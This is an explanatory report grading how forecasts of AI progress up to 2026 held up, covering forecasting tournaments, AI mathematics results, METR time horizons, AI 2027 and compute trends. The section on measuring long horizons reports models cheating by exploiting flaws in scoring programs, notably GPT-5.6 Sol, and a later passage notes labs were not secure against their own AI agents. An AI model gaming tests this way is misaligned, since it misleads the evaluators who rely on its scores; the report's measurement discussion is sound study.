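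The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. In September 2025 its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. Both groups had also made forecasts about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

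| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four results, though neither group did well. If the results were independent, the probability of all four happening would be 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'. But they were far from independent, because faster progress in AI would raise all four.

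The superforecasters had built their records largely on politics and economics, where it is usually right to assume that things will stay much the same, and that habit may have misled them about AI. But both groups overestimated progress in cheap green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI came within a point of gold in July 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, according to the AI Forecast Ledger. In their bet, Christiano's probability of 8% was close to the experts' probability, and Yudkowsky's 16% was well above that of both groups.

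### Mathematical research

Forecasts for research mathematics were wrong by even more years. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. The median answer was about 43 years, or roughly 2060.

Mathematicians who followed AI closely were also too cautious. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet at three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but the case turned out to be more ambiguous than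 she had assumed, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*.

Larger results followed in the autumn. On October 6 OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics.

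The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that by the next day, independent mathematicians had used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. OpenAI had already released a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Both problems were among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

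*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. Those forecasts came more than a month after the 722 manuscripts. Häggström wrote that the proof was a huge surprise even after the year's earlier results.

One early proof would not by itself discredit a median of 2035, but the other mathematical forecasts also expected slower progress than occurred. Benchmark scores had only partly indicated how fast this progress would be. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) traces AI's path from matching the best high-school students in mid-2025 to solving dozens of open problems in late 2026. The AI Digest forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exact, but the best model still failed on about three-fifths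 of the test at that point. Predicting the score correctly did not show how soon AI would solve open problems.

### METR's time horizon and its trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. It pays the people extra for speed or success. A person fails by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long.

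METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the chance that the model completes a task of length T is

P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when T equals h, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 2/3, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for 12 hours, or that it takes 12 hours to do the tasks.

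If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then after t months it will be

current horizon × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. The choice of d makes a large difference. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days counting only models since 2023, and 89 days counting only those since 2024.

Take Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and METR measured at 320 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, the forecast for a year later is

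320 minutes × 2^(12/4.3) ≈ 37 hours

The other doubling times give very different answers.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week of forty hours is close to the forecast from the trend since 2023, about twice the forecast from the longest trend, and less than half the forecast from the shortest.

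That is a good result for extrapolation, but nobody could have known in 2025 which period would work best. The starting point was also uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, which would put the middle forecast anywhere from 20 to 84 hours. METR also added new tasks during the year, so the two measurements are not strictly comparable.

Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast in January that allowed for some of this uncertainty. Her median for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40. By March METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure is at the upper end of her range. But at the current rate of doubling, going from 24 to 40 hours takes less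 than three months, so her error was small in time.

Other forecasters' predictions implied a slower trend. In spring 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is the long-run average. The faster trend since 2023 would have given nearly six hours. For an eight-hour horizon at 80% success, the experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028, while the faster trend would reach it around March 2027.

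Some people have instead overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. METR put GPT-5, the leading model at the time, at a little over two hours. Greenblatt found that progress had been faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

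### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If METR paid three skilled people $100 an hour to attempt a 40-hour task, it would cost $12,000, and some of the attempts might fail. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

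The test has so few long tasks that one or two lucky successes can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. When Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model solves nearly every task, the test can't measure how far its horizon extends beyond the longest ones.

Models also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026 METR found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it declined to treat any figure as reliable. Metavert lists three possible horizons:

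- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for the fact that people differ in speed and sometimes fail. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical by as much as individual testers vary, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and a measured 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend changes little because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out in the ratio of one horizon to another. The errors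 would not cancel if METR had used better testers for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the fast growth in those years may be due to the similar difficulty of the tasks rather than faster improvement in AI. However, the horizon has kept growing quickly since.

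The most serious concern is that METR's original tasks leave out work whose results a program cannot check. For its November update, METR added some tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. Its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

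Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the work in the companies' data may have been impossible for anyone to complete. A smaller test also suggests that benchmark scores overstate how well models do everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

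## How have detailed scenarios that describe 2026 held up?

Three widely read scenarios described 2026 in enough detail to grade: Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and *AI 2027* (April 2025). All three got the general direction of AI progress right. They were less accurate about politics, competition between companies and exact dates.

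### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo posted this story on LessWrong more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. The table lists five of its statements about 2025 and 2026.

| Kokotajlo's story | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: letting models run longer before they answer matters more than making them bigger | Models that reason at length raised test scores sharply from late 2024 | Right |
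| 2025: AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of regular players in an online league in 2022 | About three years too late |
| 2026: AI assistants do serious, lucrative work | Programming agents earn billions of dollars a year | Right |
| 2026: these assistants grow out of game-playing AI and keep people company in video games | Companies trained agents mostly on programming, mathematics and computer use | Wrong |
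| By 2026: AI propaganda and censorship strongly shape public opinion | Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than he feared | Mostly wrong |

The evidence for the third statement is strong. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at more than $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. But Kokotajlo was partly right for the wrong reason, because he expected the assistants to come from research on games.

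In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues called his earlier story "surprisingly successful", though wrong about many things. The successes they listed include chain-of-thought (having a model write out its reasoning), $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. In the story, the United States and China fight over chips with export controls in 2024, but the US imposed its sweeping controls in October 2022. Kokotajlo foresaw the event but expected it too late, as he did with Diplomacy. Forecasters of test scores made the same mistake in 2021 and 2022.

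### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his essay on trends in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. He expected each factor to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, so effective compute would grow tenfold a year. Nathan Delisle, who audited the essay a year later, found that the evidence roughly supported that pace.

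| Aschenbrenner's claim | State in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks | Right on tests, doubtful for whole jobs |
| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together were at roughly $60 billion in the spring | Probably missed |
| Open models fade as companies guard their methods | The best Chinese open models were three to six months behind in mid-2026 | Wrong |
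| AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | AI does much of the coding at leading companies, but people still set the goals | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | No such project by mid-2026 | Open |

He described the revenue figure as a naive extrapolation. He did better on investment, where spending has exceeded his projections.

The error that matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument is his expectation that open models, which anybody can download and run, would fall further behind proprietary ones. He thought the United States could turn its lead in computing power into a lasting strategic advantage if its companies kept their algorithms and model weights secret. But if a rival can download a model nearly as good a few months later, secrecy gives the United States only a few months' advantage. His defenders can reply that the best models are still proprietary,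 and that a few months could be decisive if AI were improving fast enough.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo has said that *AI 2027* attempts something harder than his 2021 story, which extended existing trends. *AI 2027* also extends trends for about two years, but then AI begins to speed up its own development and the pace of events changes completely. Most of what can be checked so far is in the easier, trend-based part.

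Kokotajlo and colleagues also warned readers that "much of this is guesswork". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander suggested thinking of AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That implies about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least as fast, so the authors should have expected progress to be slower than the scenario described.

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company that leads the field.

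| Date in the story | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI personal assistants struggle to find users while coding agents start to change programming | ChatGPT's agent found few regular users, and Claude Code grew quickly | Right |
| Mid-2025 | 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% | Missed |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster | Perhaps a little less than that by May, and probably much more by the autumn | Roughly right |
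| Mid-2026 | China nationalises AI research and pools its computing power | No sign of it by August | Missed |
| Mid-2026 | The leading Chinese company is about six months behind | About four months, by one index | Roughly right |

*AI 2027* also underestimated the competition. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario overestimated the gap between leading and open models, as Aschenbrenner did. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the scenario's leading AIs as a year or two ahead of the best open ones, and calls this forecast unambitious because it was already true.

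AI 2027 describes OpenBrain as able to keep out criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. In August, its authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

Some claims about late 2026 are still hard to grade. Kokotajlo and colleagues described a job market in turmoil for junior programmers and a 30% rise in share prices over the year. Junior jobs now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, but one company's hiring is weak evidence about the whole profession.

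### Grading by pace

Instead of simply counting hits and misses, the AI Futures Project asks how fast reality is moving through the story. For any quantity that rises in the scenario, the pace multiplier is

m = (months the scenario takes to reach a level) / (months reality takes to reach it)

A multiplier of 1 means the world is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, six months after publication. The scenario had forecast this for June, about two and a half months after publication, so the multiplier was about 0.4. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

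In February 2026 the authors combined such results into an overall pace of about 0.65. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised that estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9.

A multiplier can be turned into a date by dividing the scenario's remaining time by it. *AI 2027* places full automation of coding in January 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027, which are 21 and 32 months after April 2025. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 49 months, which moves the dates to December 2027 and May 2029.

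| Pace | Coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the scenario itself) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 0.7 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |

This assumes that every part of the scenario slows down by the same factor, which the authors did not fully believe. They expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow down, and with that adjustment their February dates became mid-2028 to mid-2030. The assumption could also make the dates too late, because the second half of the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. A company could lag behind the scenario for two years and then catch up once that effect became strong.

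### Problems with the grading

The authors graded their own predictions, and were lenient in some cases. They counted most of their qualitative predictions as on pace, including a long passage about how companies train models to follow written rules, which they admitted was already true when they published it. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a friendlier outside check, reached a similar result. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described this as only a month's delay. But a month is a long delay for a forecast that was only four months old, and implies progress at about 0.8 times the predicted pace.

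The choice of average affects the result more than who did the grading. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. The individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. On the even-stretch method, 0.58 puts coding automation in April 2028, and 0.84 puts it 11 months earlier, in May 2027. The choice is arguable, but the authors' reason for preferring categories is sensible, since the main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce.

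In August the authors also dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Dropping finished predictions is reasonable, but one of them was for SWE-bench Verified, where the score had risen by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Removing such a poor result raises the average even if the other results stay the same. The rise from 0.65 to between 0.7 and 0.9 therefore comes partly from a change in which predictions the authors graded.

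An error in the original publication creates another ambiguity. On METR's time horizon at 80% success, actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve, which contained the error. The published curve is fairer for judging the publication because it is the one readers saw in 2025, while the model run is more useful for judging the model.

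The lowest score, 0.17, was for uplift in research on AI software. The forecasters attributed it to a revised starting value, because they had come to believe that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had thought. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4, but its forecasters later decide that it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.22. Measured from the original starting value, uplift rose by only 0.02 of the expected 0.2, a pace of about 0.1, while measured from the revised one, it rose by 0.17, a pace of 0.85. Kokotajlo defended the low score as a harsh way of grading his own work, since uplift had grown at about the rate he had expected. But the level also matters, because a company whose researchers get less help than expected is behind schedule even if that help is growing at the expected rate.

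### How the forecasters moved their dates

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of when AI milestones will be reached, separately from its grading of the scenario. The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The table gives the median forecasts for an Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would value more than all its human software engineers.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
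|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements explain part of the April change. METR had revised its test, and new models had continued the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder requires, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, going from one year to three takes a little over six months, so this second change could account for about a third of his revision.

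The forecasters also gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting early automation. They argued that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been good evidence against one arriving by then. The argument is sound, but the researchers' predictions are weak evidence because optimists are more likely to work at AI companies.

### Extrapolating uplift

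In August the forecasters added a method based on how much AI speeds up programming. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they tracked the quantity above 1 and assumed that it doubles at a steady rate. The time left is then

months = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were U₀ = 2, U₁ = 20 and d = 5. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, ending in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it takes about 15 months, ending in November 2027.

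The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported that their coding uplift had grown from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened it because the newest model, Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-term trend. They also thought employees probably overestimate their own uplift. If everyone overestimates by a constant amount, the growth rate can still be roughly right, but if employees become more enthusiastic, the surveys could show rising uplift even when actual uplift hasn't changed.

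The starting value is even harder to estimate. An experiment by METR found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR (2026) considered the result unreliable and probably too low, because many developers had refused to take part if they had to work without AI. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. In July the METR researcher Thomas Kwa used the growth in Anthropic's merged code to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

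With the other values unchanged, each starting point gives a very different date.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Months left | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lowest result of METR's experiment | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |

The forecasters said their three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave surprisingly similar dates. This agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, since he had chosen the inputs before calculating the results. It is somewhat reassuring, though he chose the inputs for all three methods and had the same general view of AI each time.

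### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision followed a study of Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study, which included about fifteen interviews and required the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment for the work.

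METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of this speedup and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, making the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to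 benchmarks than its rivals do.

Readers can't check the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge the 80% figure. METR also disclosed that one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work.

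Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the reasons. She works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. If a share s of normal progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more training compute, and algorithmic progress becomes A times as fast, then

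overall pace = (1 − s) + sA

For overall progress to run at twice its normal pace, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor A, which is 3 if algorithms provide half of normal progress and 2.5 if they provide two-thirds. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become A² times as productive. Cotra put this at four to nine times, then raised it to roughly ten because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

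That is far above the 2 that Kokotajlo assumed for coding in August. Using 10 in his formula leaves only about one more doubling, or five months. The comparison is rough because Cotra's figure covers all research labour, but it shows how strongly METR's result conflicted with the forecasters' starting value.

### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, 2^0.8, gives the same figure.) They calculated that this put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. On that estimate, the world had reached in 19 months the point that the scenario reaches in 24, a pace multiplier of about 1.3. In February, the closest equivalent measure, uplift, had scored 0.17.

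Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the three versions of the forecasters' model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. All of the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By their definition, this milestone is reached when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had earlier given an even chance of reaching it before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

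Several methods supported the change. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave a date of late 2027, and extrapolating its staff's self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. The forecasters also took their August model, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's result, and got a median of February 2027. All of these methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

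Filtering the old model has a further problem. An observation to which a model gave less than 4% is a reason to trust that model less, including its account of what happens next. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and 10% confident in an alternative that gave it 20%. After seeing the result, confidence in the first model should fall to

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 64%

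Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their model had been wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. METR's range is wide, so the true acceleration may have been well below 1.7, which makes the result somewhat less surprising.

### Learning or instability?

Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later became uneasy about what people were concluding from them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR had studied the automation of AI research, while most of the disagreement lies elsewhere. People who predict later dates often accept that AI may soon do AI research, but they doubt that such an AI would quickly master everything else, because other fields need data that someone has to collect in the world. METR's report does not cover the step from automating AI research to mastering other fields.

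Tadepalli also proposed a rival explanation for the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies use many other chips to test ideas. If Anthropic had greatly increased its experiments, algorithms could have improved faster with less help from AI. The evidence needed to settle this is probably redacted.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, defended a large revision in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He wrote that AI was speeding up research more than he had expected and was also improving faster, which are separate reasons to expect automation sooner. He was less certain whether progress would keep accelerating after automation, since the gains from each improvement have to outpace the growing difficulty of the next one.

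Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complained that the forecasters had moved too late, since the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The forecasters could answer that a company's claim about itself deserves less trust than an outside investigation, even a redacted one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of their revision but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

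The timing partly supports his complaint. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July 15. The forecasters published their August dates a month later.

Good forecasters can change direction. If they could tell that their next revision would be towards earlier dates, they should already have moved their forecasts earlier. The direction of good revisions is therefore unpredictable, and some will reverse earlier ones. The August forecasts also had wide ranges. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070, so a large move towards 2027 was still within the range he had published.

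A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* asked how volatile the estimates were in response to each new data point. Probability theory offers a way to check. Let p₀ be a forecaster's first probability for an event with a fixed deadline, and p₁ the latest one. If the forecaster revises consistently, then on average

sum of (each change in p)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)

The right-hand side measures how much more certain the forecaster has become. Over many questions, large movements should come with large gains in certainty. Suppose someone gives AGI before 2028 a 40% chance, lowers it to 15% and then raises it to 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.185, which is a large movement, but p(1 − p) has risen from 0.24 to 0.25, so the forecaster is no more certain than at the start.

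During 2025, Kokotajlo's dates also moved later, and they have since moved earlier again. On a single question, this is only weak evidence of overreaction, because a real surprise, such as METR's report, would produce the same pattern. The April revision looks more like instability, because part of it came from lowering the requirement for an Automated Coder after seeing one impressive model.

Frequent revision also makes the forecasts harder to grade. The main milestone changed from an Automated Coder in August to a Superhuman AI Researcher in November. Since August, the forecasts have also applied only if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The condition is reasonable because the forecasters want a pause, but if development slows partially in 2027, people could disagree about whether a missed date counts against the forecast.

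## What did projections for 2026 get right and wrong about training compute, chips and spending?

By 2026, companies were spending more on AI and earning more from it than most forecasters had expected. Their largest data centres were roughly as big as projected, but the largest training runs had grown more slowly than expected. A predicted shortage of high-quality text has not yet stopped developers from training larger models.

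### Training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) fitted a line to the training compute of about fifteen well-known AI systems from 2012 to 2017. It estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about tenfold a year.

Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and usually assumed that they ran at a third of their top speed. AlexNet, the image-recognition system at the start of the period, ran on two gaming chips for five or six days, which comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind unveiled in October 2017, used about 300,000 times as much, or 1.5 × 10²³. If the trend had continued for the 107 months to September 2026, the largest run would have used

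1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(107/3.4) ≈ 4 × 10³² FLOP

The 100,000 chips that OpenAI used this year for its GPT-6 Astra model would need more than 100,000 years for that.

OpenAI did not forecast 2026, and even its claim that the trend in training compute could continue for "several more years" was wrong. GPT-3, one of the largest training runs of 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, while the trend implied about 8 × 10²⁵.

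Researchers had started from one or two chips, so they could use many times more each year without spending much. OpenAI put the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 at under $10 million and the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year, and concluded that absolute limits "remain far away". But if a cluster cost $5 million and chips gave 40% more computing per dollar each year, spending would still have had to grow sevenfold a year to sustain the growth in computing. A single cluster would then have used up the world's hardware budget by 2024. Within two months, Carey (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" and questioned it in *Interpreting AI compute trends*.

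Later estimates are much lower. Epoch AI puts growth for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest run it lists is Grok 4, which Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourteen months of growth at the central rate gives

5 × 10²⁶ × 5^(14/12) ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

for September 2026. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives nearly 6 × 10²⁷.

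In *AI 2027*, a fictional company has already trained a public model with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025. The actual training runs seem to have been smaller. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though it called its uncertainty "extremely wide".

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It said the model was built on its largest training run yet, with more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* has the right unit in its headline but in one place gives the figure as 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000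 racks would need about 14 gigawatts, far more than any existing site has.

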